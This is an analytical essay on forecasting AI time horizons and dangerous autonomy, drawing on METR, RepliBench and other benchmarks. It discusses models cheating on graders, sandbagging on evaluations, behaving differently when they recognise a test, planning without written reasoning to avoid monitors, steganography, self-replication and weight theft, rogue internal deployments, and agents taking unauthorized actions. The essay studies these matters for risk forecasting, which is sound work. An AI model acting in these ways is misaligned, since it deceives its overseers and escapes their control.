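METR's fitting code also contained a mistake. Until 3 March 2026 it penalized steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the first four rows of the table above date from before the correction. An error of 20% is small compared with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but resampling could not have revealed it, because the bootstrap repeated the mistake in every fit.

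### A handful of public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so models could have seen them or their solutions during training. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon of most models by only 5 to 10%, in either direction, but it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop comes from four AI research tasks. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised these four. Barry considers the high scores legitimate, because the tasks reward gradual optimisation and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this. If they are legitimate, the drop shows how much a few long tasks can affect the result. A forecaster interested in automated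 AI research might prefer to keep these tasks, since they resemble the dangerous work more closely than most of the suite does.

### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimated the actual error by comparing several people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with times measured later. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true value, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful timings narrows the first factor to about 1.65, but most of the longest tasks have only an estimate.

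Random errors of this kind can bias estimates of a model's time horizon. Many of the tasks listed as longest have overestimated times, so a model that solves a "20-hour" task may really have solved a 10-hour one. This inflates the 50% horizon of the strongest models. The 80% horizon tends to be too low, because it is more sensitive to tasks that are harder than their listed time suggests.

Barry tried two corrections. The simple one treats every task listed above eight hours as an eight-hour task, and it lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but a computer can add more of them and see what happens:

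1. Multiply each task's length by a random factor, drawn so that the added error has λ times the variance of the error already there. Do this 200 times for each value of λ.
2. Fit the success curve to every altered dataset and record how far the model's horizon has moved.
3. Describe the relation by the formula: new horizon ÷ original horizon = exp(bλ), where b comes from the fit.
4. Set λ to −1, which corresponds to removing the original error. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−b).

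For Opus 4.6, adding as much error as the data already contain raises the 50% horizon by about 56% on average. Removing the existing error should therefore divide that horizon by 1.56, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raise the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. This assumes that the same relation holds at error levels lower than those in the data. Across simulations, the effect of the extra error on the 50% horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

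After this correction, the choice of curve makes little difference. Four versions of the curve had put Opus 4.6 between about 8 and 12 hours, and they now put it between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This agreement is a reason to take the lower figures seriously, although all four versions share the same assumptions about the errors. On the private tasks alone, the corrected estimates run from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally stay inside METR's intervals. That is true of most choices individually, but combining the correction with the restriction to private tasks puts the central estimate at the very bottom of METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

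ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from November 2026 found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Applying this increase on top of the SIMEX correction would bring Opus 4.6 back up to roughly 10 or 11 hours. The two corrections come from separate analyses and may overlap, so the combined estimate is rough, but it suggests that errors in the human times do not badly inflate the headline figure of 12 hours.

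ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in the human times when calculating the horizons, which made the confidence intervals only 14% wider. Errors that are independent from task to task partly average out over 228 tasks, but an error that affects all the timings in the same way does not. The factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier comes from an error of this shared kind. It is how far the horizons would shift if the people METR timed were all faster, or all slower, than typical professionals by as much as one professional usually differs from another.

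### Successes that should not count

A model can also pass a task by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and rescore them where necessary. The January update also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to exploit. Long tasks remain the most vulnerable to cheating, because agents have more time to find a loophole and reviewers have a longer record to read.

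Even a few missed cases could matter. There are 19 tasks longer than eight hours, so two false passes would raise the success rate on those tasks by about ten percentage points. If a model's true success rate at 12 hours were 40% instead of 50%, its horizon on a curve with a β of 0.6 would be about 6 hours instead of 12. The actual effect would be smaller because the shorter tasks also constrain the curve.

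A model may also fail a task it can do, because it ran out of its text allowance or deliberately underperformed. These errors are more worrying than false passes for an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A false pass makes the danger seem nearer than it is, but a deliberate failure could let a developer release a model that already has the ability. METR checks whether each model had enough allowance, and its *Progress Report* describes improved monitors for both cheating and deliberate underperformance.

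### Tasks of equal length are not equally difficult

Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the record of which AI systems had solved it, then tested how well the time humans need predicts that difficulty. Human time is a good predictor across the whole suite, but tasks of the same length still vary a good deal in difficulty. If only task length and luck mattered, a model's repeated attempts at a given task would be all passes or all failures about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%, so a given model mostly either can do a given task or can't.

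Running each task 16 times instead of 8 would narrow the interval only slightly, because the extra attempts would mostly repeat the results of the first ones. Narrowing it much further requires new tasks, and long tasks are the slowest and most expensive to build and time.

Opus 4.6 was similarly uneven on the longest tasks. Cotra notes that it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. A developer worried about a particular chain of dangerous actions should therefore test that chain or close substitutes for it.

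The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, has little effect on today's H0. It mainly changes the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, METR's kind of curve and the two new ones nearly coincide. The new curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, with most of the improvement coming from the older models.

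Another flat stretch could lie among the longer tasks, where there are no data yet. If four-week tasks were hardly more difficult than one-week tasks, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon from one week to four. Cotra sees a reason to expect something like this, because a month-long software project usually divides into parts, while the debugging of a single failing test can't usefully be split among several people. An AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a long but easily divided project wouldn't count as hard.

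Nguyen and Fithian also scored each AI system's ability without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's plot therefore tracks some general software ability very closely. The conversion into hours is less well supported, which matters when the threshold comes from outside the test.

### Errors that move the level and errors that bend the trend

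The estimated doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon estimate because many errors affect all models alike. Even if every horizon is off by the same factor of 2.3, all the points on the logarithmic plot shift equally and the slope does not change.

Errors that grow with a model's ability change the slope. In a SIMEX analysis, errors in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5 and a large effect on Opus 4.6. Suppose the measured horizon doubles every 4 months for two years, or six times, and the last measurement is too high by a factor of 1.56. The true horizon then doubled only 5.4 times, or about once every 4.5 months. A line fitted through many models would move less, since only the latest points are inflated. METR's fitting mistake had a similar effect, because the penalty raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

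Changing the tasks had a larger effect than either. When METR moved from its first suite to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-4's new value is below its old 95% interval, which began at 4 minutes, even though the two suites share most of their tasks. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A bootstrap cannot account for this because it only resamples tasks already in the suite.

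METR may also have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. They would have finished faster than a typical professional, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. The measured horizons of recent models would then be too low while those of older models stayed about right, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error without data that METR has not published.

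## Allowing for uneven abilities

METR measures its time horizon almost entirely on software tasks. An AI that ran a research programme, or kept itself going outside its developer's control, would also have to choose experiments worth running, use websites built for people, get past identity checks and avoid notice. If dangerous autonomy requires all of these skills, it arrives only when the last of them does. Software is one of the things models do best, so a date based on the software horizon alone is probably too early.

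A broader index does not solve the problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where every unit is the same size. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores do not provide one, because they come from the same software tasks as METR's horizons. General indexes can also fail to measure what an employer needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met the standard for an employee at the research group Epoch AI, although both rank at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

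### Horizons outside software

In July 2025 METR compared horizons on nine benchmarks from different domains. The median doubling time was about 4 months, but the range ran from 2.5 to 17. Closing a tenfold gap takes 8 months at the fastest of those rates and 56 at the slowest. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use, which comes from the same comparison, puts computer use 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years if both double every 4 months. The models compared are long out of date, so a forecaster should use the comparison for the size of the spread and measure current levels again.

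Training methods partly explain why abilities are uneven. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

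*Think Fast* (2026) measured a different skill, solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Developers look for dangerous plans partly by reading a model's written reasoning, so a model that can plan without writing anything down has part of what it would need to avoid notice. The same researchers later ran their 37 benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning).

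The researchers' usual method put Astra's 50% horizon at 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit the curve reliably. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, the estimate was 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to 5 hours. A reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict these failures. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, up from 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5 and already past the 7 minutes they had forecast for 2028.

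Even this one skill is very uneven. Sixteen of the benchmarks gave usable horizons of their own, and these ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. The longest is about 600 times the shortest, which is more than nine doublings, or three years at 4 months each. The gains since GPT-5.5 varied as well:

| Category | Benchmarks | GPT-5.5, average score | GPT-6 Astra, average score |
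|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 5 | 39% | 89% |
| Language and strategy | 4 | 59% | 82% |
| Puzzles | 6 | 19% | 42% |
| Software and cybersecurity | 6 | 63% | 78% |
| Mathematics and science | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Sabotage and monitoring | 5 | 66% | 76% |
| Steganography | 4 | 81% | 81% |

Categories that started near 100% had less room to rise, but that does not explain why steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, stayed at its initial 81% while abstract reasoning more than doubled.

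### Research judgment

Choosing what to work on is probably the hardest part of research to test, because nobody can check the answer quickly. METR included two tasks of this kind in the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026.

In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear the bar without being one that METR would want to use. Two verbal grades a year apart show that models improved but are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

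In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had used a dataset of this type called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built it by collecting 560 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as decision theory and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against those positions (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Experts rated each argument using a rubric that, according to Epoch AI, covers seven qualities, including how strong the argument is and how central it is to the position. They could do this without knowing the right answer to the philosophical question.

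A model rates the same arguments, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Experts disagree somewhat, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two smaller tests into an index and put its practical ceiling at 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that models will approach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

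Models did worse at judging research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept the 92 pairs on which their preferences were clearest. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50 to 70%, so the result is weak evidence that the model did better than guessing.

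METR saw the same contrast when it tested models before release. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. By September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

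Reasonable forecasts of when AI systems will have research judgment range from a year away, if the trend on LMCA carries over to real research decisions, to many years away, if models remain close to guessing about which project to pursue. I would not narrow that range on present evidence, because recognising a bad argument takes much less skill than setting a laboratory's direction.

### Best performance and reliable performance

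A model may also have a skill but apply it unreliably. In the June tests, METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from early 2026, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found that agents were significantly less reliable than human experts.

Small failure rates add up over a long chain of actions. If a plan has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 97% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 54% of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better, but if it misreads the same kind of instruction every time, trying again won't help.

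The level of performance that matters therefore depends on the step. An agent looking for a poorly protected server can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so its best performance matters. Getting past an alert monitor may allow only one attempt, so the forecaster needs a horizon at a high success rate for that step. Requiring a higher success rate can make the horizon much shorter. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's horizon without written reasoning falls from 19 minutes at 50% success to 1.5 minutes at 80%.

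### Self-replication in parts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a benchmark that separately tests the abilities an AI would need for one dangerous process, copying itself and keeping the copies running. *RepliBench* (2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, an agent has to create and deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers check whether each copy can do the same.

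The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protected by simple security. They had trouble with the identity checks that businesses run on new customers, and with setting up copies that would last.

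These scores count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model with only about a 7% chance of success per attempt will pass half the time. This standard is sensible for steps that an AI could repeat without being noticed, but too generous for an identity check that locks the account after one failure.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* appears to have the newest published scores, from the third quarter of 2025. The five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but weak at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. More than a year of progress has followed, so these results are now a lower bound on current abilities. In the study that Futurism described, models broke into another server and copied themselves there, which suggests that at least one of the weak abilities has improved.

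A forecaster should consider each skill separately. *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, combines performance on five tasks into one overall score and also classifies models. Any such average can mislead, because an AI that is perfect at nine necessary skills but fails completely at the tenth averages 90% and cannot replicate. The Institute acknowledges that even full marks would leave doubt, because the tasks are simplified and the list of skills may be incomplete.

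### Turning component dates into one date

If an AI needs every skill, the crossing date is the latest of the skills' forecast dates, but if any one of several routes is enough, it is the earliest of the routes' dates.

Suppose there are three skills, and the forecast for each is a normal distribution with a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 12. If the dates are independent, the latest of the three averages 0.846 standard deviations, or about 10 months, later than the mean, and the earliest averages the same amount earlier. The latest therefore averages 34 months and the earliest averages 14. Two forecasters who agree about every skill can differ by 20 months if one thinks an AI needs all three and the other thinks one is enough.

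The dates are unlikely to be independent. More computing power or a better training method would bring many skills forward together. To represent this, write each date as

T_i = 24 + 12 × (√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × E_i)

where S is a standard normal variable shared by all three skills, each E_i is an independent one belonging to a single skill, and ρ is the correlation between any two dates. The shared part moves all three dates equally, so only the separate parts can spread them out. The latest date then averages 24 + 10.2 × √(1 − ρ) months, and the earliest averages 24 − 10.2 × √(1 − ρ).

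| Correlation ρ | Latest, average | Earliest, average | Chance that all three arrive within 12 months | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 months | 14 months | 0.4% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31 months | 17 months | 3% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 19 months | 7% | 26% |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 16% | 16% |

The fourth column matters most to a developer relying on an inability argument. Assuming independence makes the lack of several skills look like very strong protection, because the chance that a system gains all of them within a year is only 0.4%. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about eight times higher. The choice of correlation is a judgment. Skills that companies train in the same way, such as coding and mathematics, will probably arrive at highly correlated dates. Coding and research judgment may be less closely linked if reinforcement learning keeps helping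 one more than the other.

When the expected dates are far apart, the forecast depends almost entirely on the weakest skill. For example, if two skills have independent arrival dates with means of 12 and 36 months and standard deviations of 12 months, the later date averages just under 37 months. Measuring the first skill better would therefore hardly change the forecast. For automated research, this is a reason to spend less effort refining the software horizon and more testing judgment.

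Forecasting a real threat usually requires both rules. The AI needs every skill on a given route, so the forecaster uses the latest skill date for each route, then picks the earliest date across routes. An AI surviving on the open internet would need to rent servers and pass identity checks, but an agent already running inside an AI company might need to do neither. METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. A forecast based only on the RepliBench skills that models are worst at would miss that route and give a date that is too late.

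Help from people or tools can also make up for a skill the model lacks. *RepliBench* notes that human assistance could make replication possible before models master the remaining parts. If a person passes the identity check for the AI, the forecaster should use the date when that help becomes available, if it is earlier than the model's date for the skill. Suppose two skills are expected in 24 months and a third in 48, and the dates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 12 months. The date when all three are available averages about 49 months. If someone can supply the third skill from the start, the average drops to 31.

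An AI that needs a willing human accomplice doesn't yet meet the definition of dangerous autonomy, but it may do the same harm. A developer should therefore also forecast when AI could do that harm with human help. Thresholds for automated research already differ in how much human help they allow. Anthropic's acceleration test lets its researchers keep choosing the direction while AI does the rest, so models could help the company cross that threshold without having good judgment themselves. Its replacement test requires models to do all of the researchers' work, so they can't meet it until they have good judgment.

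## Correcting for the gap between tests and real work

An AI that passes 40-hour software tests may still fail at 40 hours of a company's actual work. Real work has unclear goals, surroundings that change, other people with plans of their own, and results that no program can score. If the threshold H* refers to real work but the present horizon H0 comes from tests, the forecaster has to correct for the difference. The simplest way is to add a term to the formula:

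months to crossing = D × (log2(H*/H0) + g)

Here g is the gap between the test horizon and the real-work horizon, measured in doublings. If models can manage real tasks only a quarter as long as the test tasks they can manage, g is 2, which makes the forecast date 8 months later at a doubling time of 4 months. If models can manage longer tasks in real work than in tests, g is negative and the date is earlier. If H* is a test horizon, g is zero.

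### What the test tasks leave out

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the METR researchers' own list of the main differences between their tests and real work. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgment about what is worth doing. The model has nobody to cooperate or compete with. It seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, one mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and its environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. An AI hiding from its developer would face nearly the opposite conditions, since people would be looking for it and a single mistake could give it away.

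METR also rated its tasks for messiness on 16 factors. On the messier half, no model from early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. Those models are long out of date, but a program could score even the messier tasks, so they were tidier than much real work.

METR also mostly timed people who were new to the problem, and people work faster on code they know. On issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. By that ratio, a model with a 40-hour horizon in outsiders' time has a horizon of 2 to 8 hours in insiders' time. If the threshold is a month of work by a company's own researcher, g would be between 2.3 and 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at a doubling time of 4 months.

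A forecaster who knows the units differ can convert between them, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the horizons are badly inflated and that nobody can make the graph useful. The conversion is rough because the ratio comes from one organization's code, and it probably shrinks on long projects, since an outsider who spends months on a project becomes an insider. Companies can also write down what an insider knows. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the code-hosting site GitHub now holds about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md, which contain instructions for coding agents.

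### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on its solution. In March, METR (2026) examined how many of the passing solutions would be accepted by the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for how much maintainers' decisions vary.

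Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The models' average score fell by 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

Because the same models did the same tasks under both standards, a forecaster can turn the result into a value for g. On METR's success curve, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals β(ln h − ln t). Let p be the success rate on the test and q the success rate by the real-world standard. If β is the same for both, subtracting one equation from the other removes the task length t and leaves:

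g = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] / (β × ln 2)

The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, and their adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%. In log odds, these rates are 0.24 and −0.75, a difference of about 1. With β at 0.9, which fits the models that Kwa and colleagues studied, g is 1.6 doublings. With β at 0.6, the value for Claude Opus 4.6, g is 2.4 doublings. At a doubling time of 4 months, the correction adds 6 to 10 months. Sampling error could shift g by about another half a doubling in either direction. β also comes from METR's own tasks, so it may not apply to SWE-bench.

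This estimate is probably too high for a well-run agent. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on the models' ability.

The study gives little reason to expect the gap to widen. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a widening gap, a narrowing one or no change.

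### More code, but few more releases

In a trial from February to June 2025, METR also timed experienced open-source developers on tasks they had already planned to do, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves, so anyone judging by that benchmark would have expected AI to save time.

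METR's second trial did not find that slowdown again. The trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no change. These results correspond to the speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo used as a rough lower bound.

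METR thinks these figures are too low, partly because some AI enthusiasts stayed away. Between 30 and 50% of the developers also left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long each task had taken.

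A company that made AI coding a priority had larger gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many accepted code changes per engineer. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached that target. When the researchers controlled for everything else that changed from month to month, they attributed a 1.5-fold increase to AI.

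By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-written, but the share of changes it later had to undo had not risen. This is evidence against the idea that half of AI-written code is unusable. However, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes and increasingly approving them without comment. Acceptance may therefore be a weaker sign of quality than it was in 2024, which can mislead forecasters who rely on field data instead of test results.

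The gains shrink further between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools.

| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three generations |
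|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use did not. In September 2026, 16.5 million public commits on GitHub credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year before. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, such counts don't show how much usable software resulted.

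Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½ × x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

where x is the factor by which the amount of code grows while human effort stays the same. A 2.8-fold increase in code raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited amount of code could raise it by only 26%.

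Little of this belongs in g when the threshold is dangerous autonomy. The release figures largely measure how fast people can review and publish, and an AI acting without human help would not wait for people to do either. These figures matter much more for Anthropic's acceleration test, because it measures the speed of research that people still direct and check.

### Paid projects and stricter reviews

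Newer tests come closer to real work, and scores on them are rising quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the original instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

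In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, succeeded on 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%.

The formula for g can also compare two dates. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes 5 doublings of the horizon with β at 0.9, and 8 with β at 0.6. Over the same 13 months, a software horizon that doubles every 4 months would have doubled about 3 times. The gap between software tests and paid projects therefore shrank by roughly 2 to 5 doublings. The 2.5% starting figure is uncertain because it represents only six of 240 projects, but the gap clearly shrank.

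A large gap remained for GPT-6 Astra, whose software horizon is about 40 hours. If every project took the median 11.5 hours, a 20.8% success rate would imply a horizon of 1 to 3 hours, which makes g about 4 to 5. Much of this gap reflects weaker skills in areas such as design, audio and video. A forecaster who has already allowed for uneven abilities shouldn't subtract that part of the gap again.

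The index also leaves out some of the things that METR's tasks leave out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The instructions and files had to contain everything the agent needed, so it never had to find out what the client wanted.

FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a maintainer would accept a model's code. More than 20 maintainers helped write its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model must send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest the old way. The program behaved correctly, but the solution failed because a later change to the function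 could have sent parts of the same message to different places.

In June, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. In Anthropic's November results for FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. The June and November scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so a forecaster cannot draw a trend through them, but the jump between the two Fable models suggests fast progress. A model's share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as its score, and usually higher, because a solution that misses any essential requirement gets zero and the others get a weighted score for quality, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains for an earlier version.

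### When tests show less than a model can do

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers can do it badly by writing a poor prompt, providing the wrong tools, or stopping the model before it has finished. Lu and colleagues guard against part of this by running each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reporting the best level. If better elicitation raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, then with β at 0.6 the horizon nearly doubles, which brings the crossing date forward by about 4 months.

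Safeguards can also lower a score. When Fable 5.2's filters flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model often answers instead. Anthropic reports most of Fable 5.2's results with these safeguards on, but gives cybersecurity results for Claude Mythos 5.2. A forecaster interested in what an AI could do inside the company should use results without safeguards where they exist.

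The tests may be too strict. OpenAI points out that many coding tests were written to check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works. This had little effect in the maintainer study. Reviewers checked failed solutions to 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid answer for only one.

The gap is harder to correct for when models recognize that they are being tested. METR wrote in early 2026 that AI systems typically recognize tests, and that they can and do behave better in response. METR was discussing whether models would take harmful actions, but added that capable models may also moderate their performance on other evaluations. If a model performs below its ability because it recognizes a test, g is negative by an unknown amount, and running more tasks of the same kind won't reveal it. METR is exploring ways to detect when a model is reasoning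 about being tested, as well as highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether the simulations are feasible.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs initially counted as successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours. A benchmark without such a review could considerably overstate what models can do on long tasks.

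Testing agents in the real world avoids some of these problems. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues ran an experiment that gave early warning of AI-generated spam in app stores. One such experiment can show that an ability exists, but estimating a success rate requires many.

### Unauthorized actions on real systems

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI agents took unauthorized actions on real systems in 2026. These incidents show that agents can use some of the skills needed for dangerous autonomy outside tests, even when nobody is trying to elicit them. A forecaster therefore has no good reason to assume that g is positive for breaking into computer systems.

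The incidents don't show that AI has crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, so the success rate can't be calculated, and breaking into a system is only one of the steps required. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the leading AI companies have crossed a shared capability threshold.

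In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see the incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. They are cautiously optimistic that developers can keep control of stronger agents if they invest enough in it. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to how uneven AI abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly cybersecurity skills could improve.

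METR similarly judged that the agents it studied inside AI companies in early 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined attempt to shut it down. The agents were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering. But METR expected these weaknesses to offer less protection within months, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on the warning that small incidents provide.

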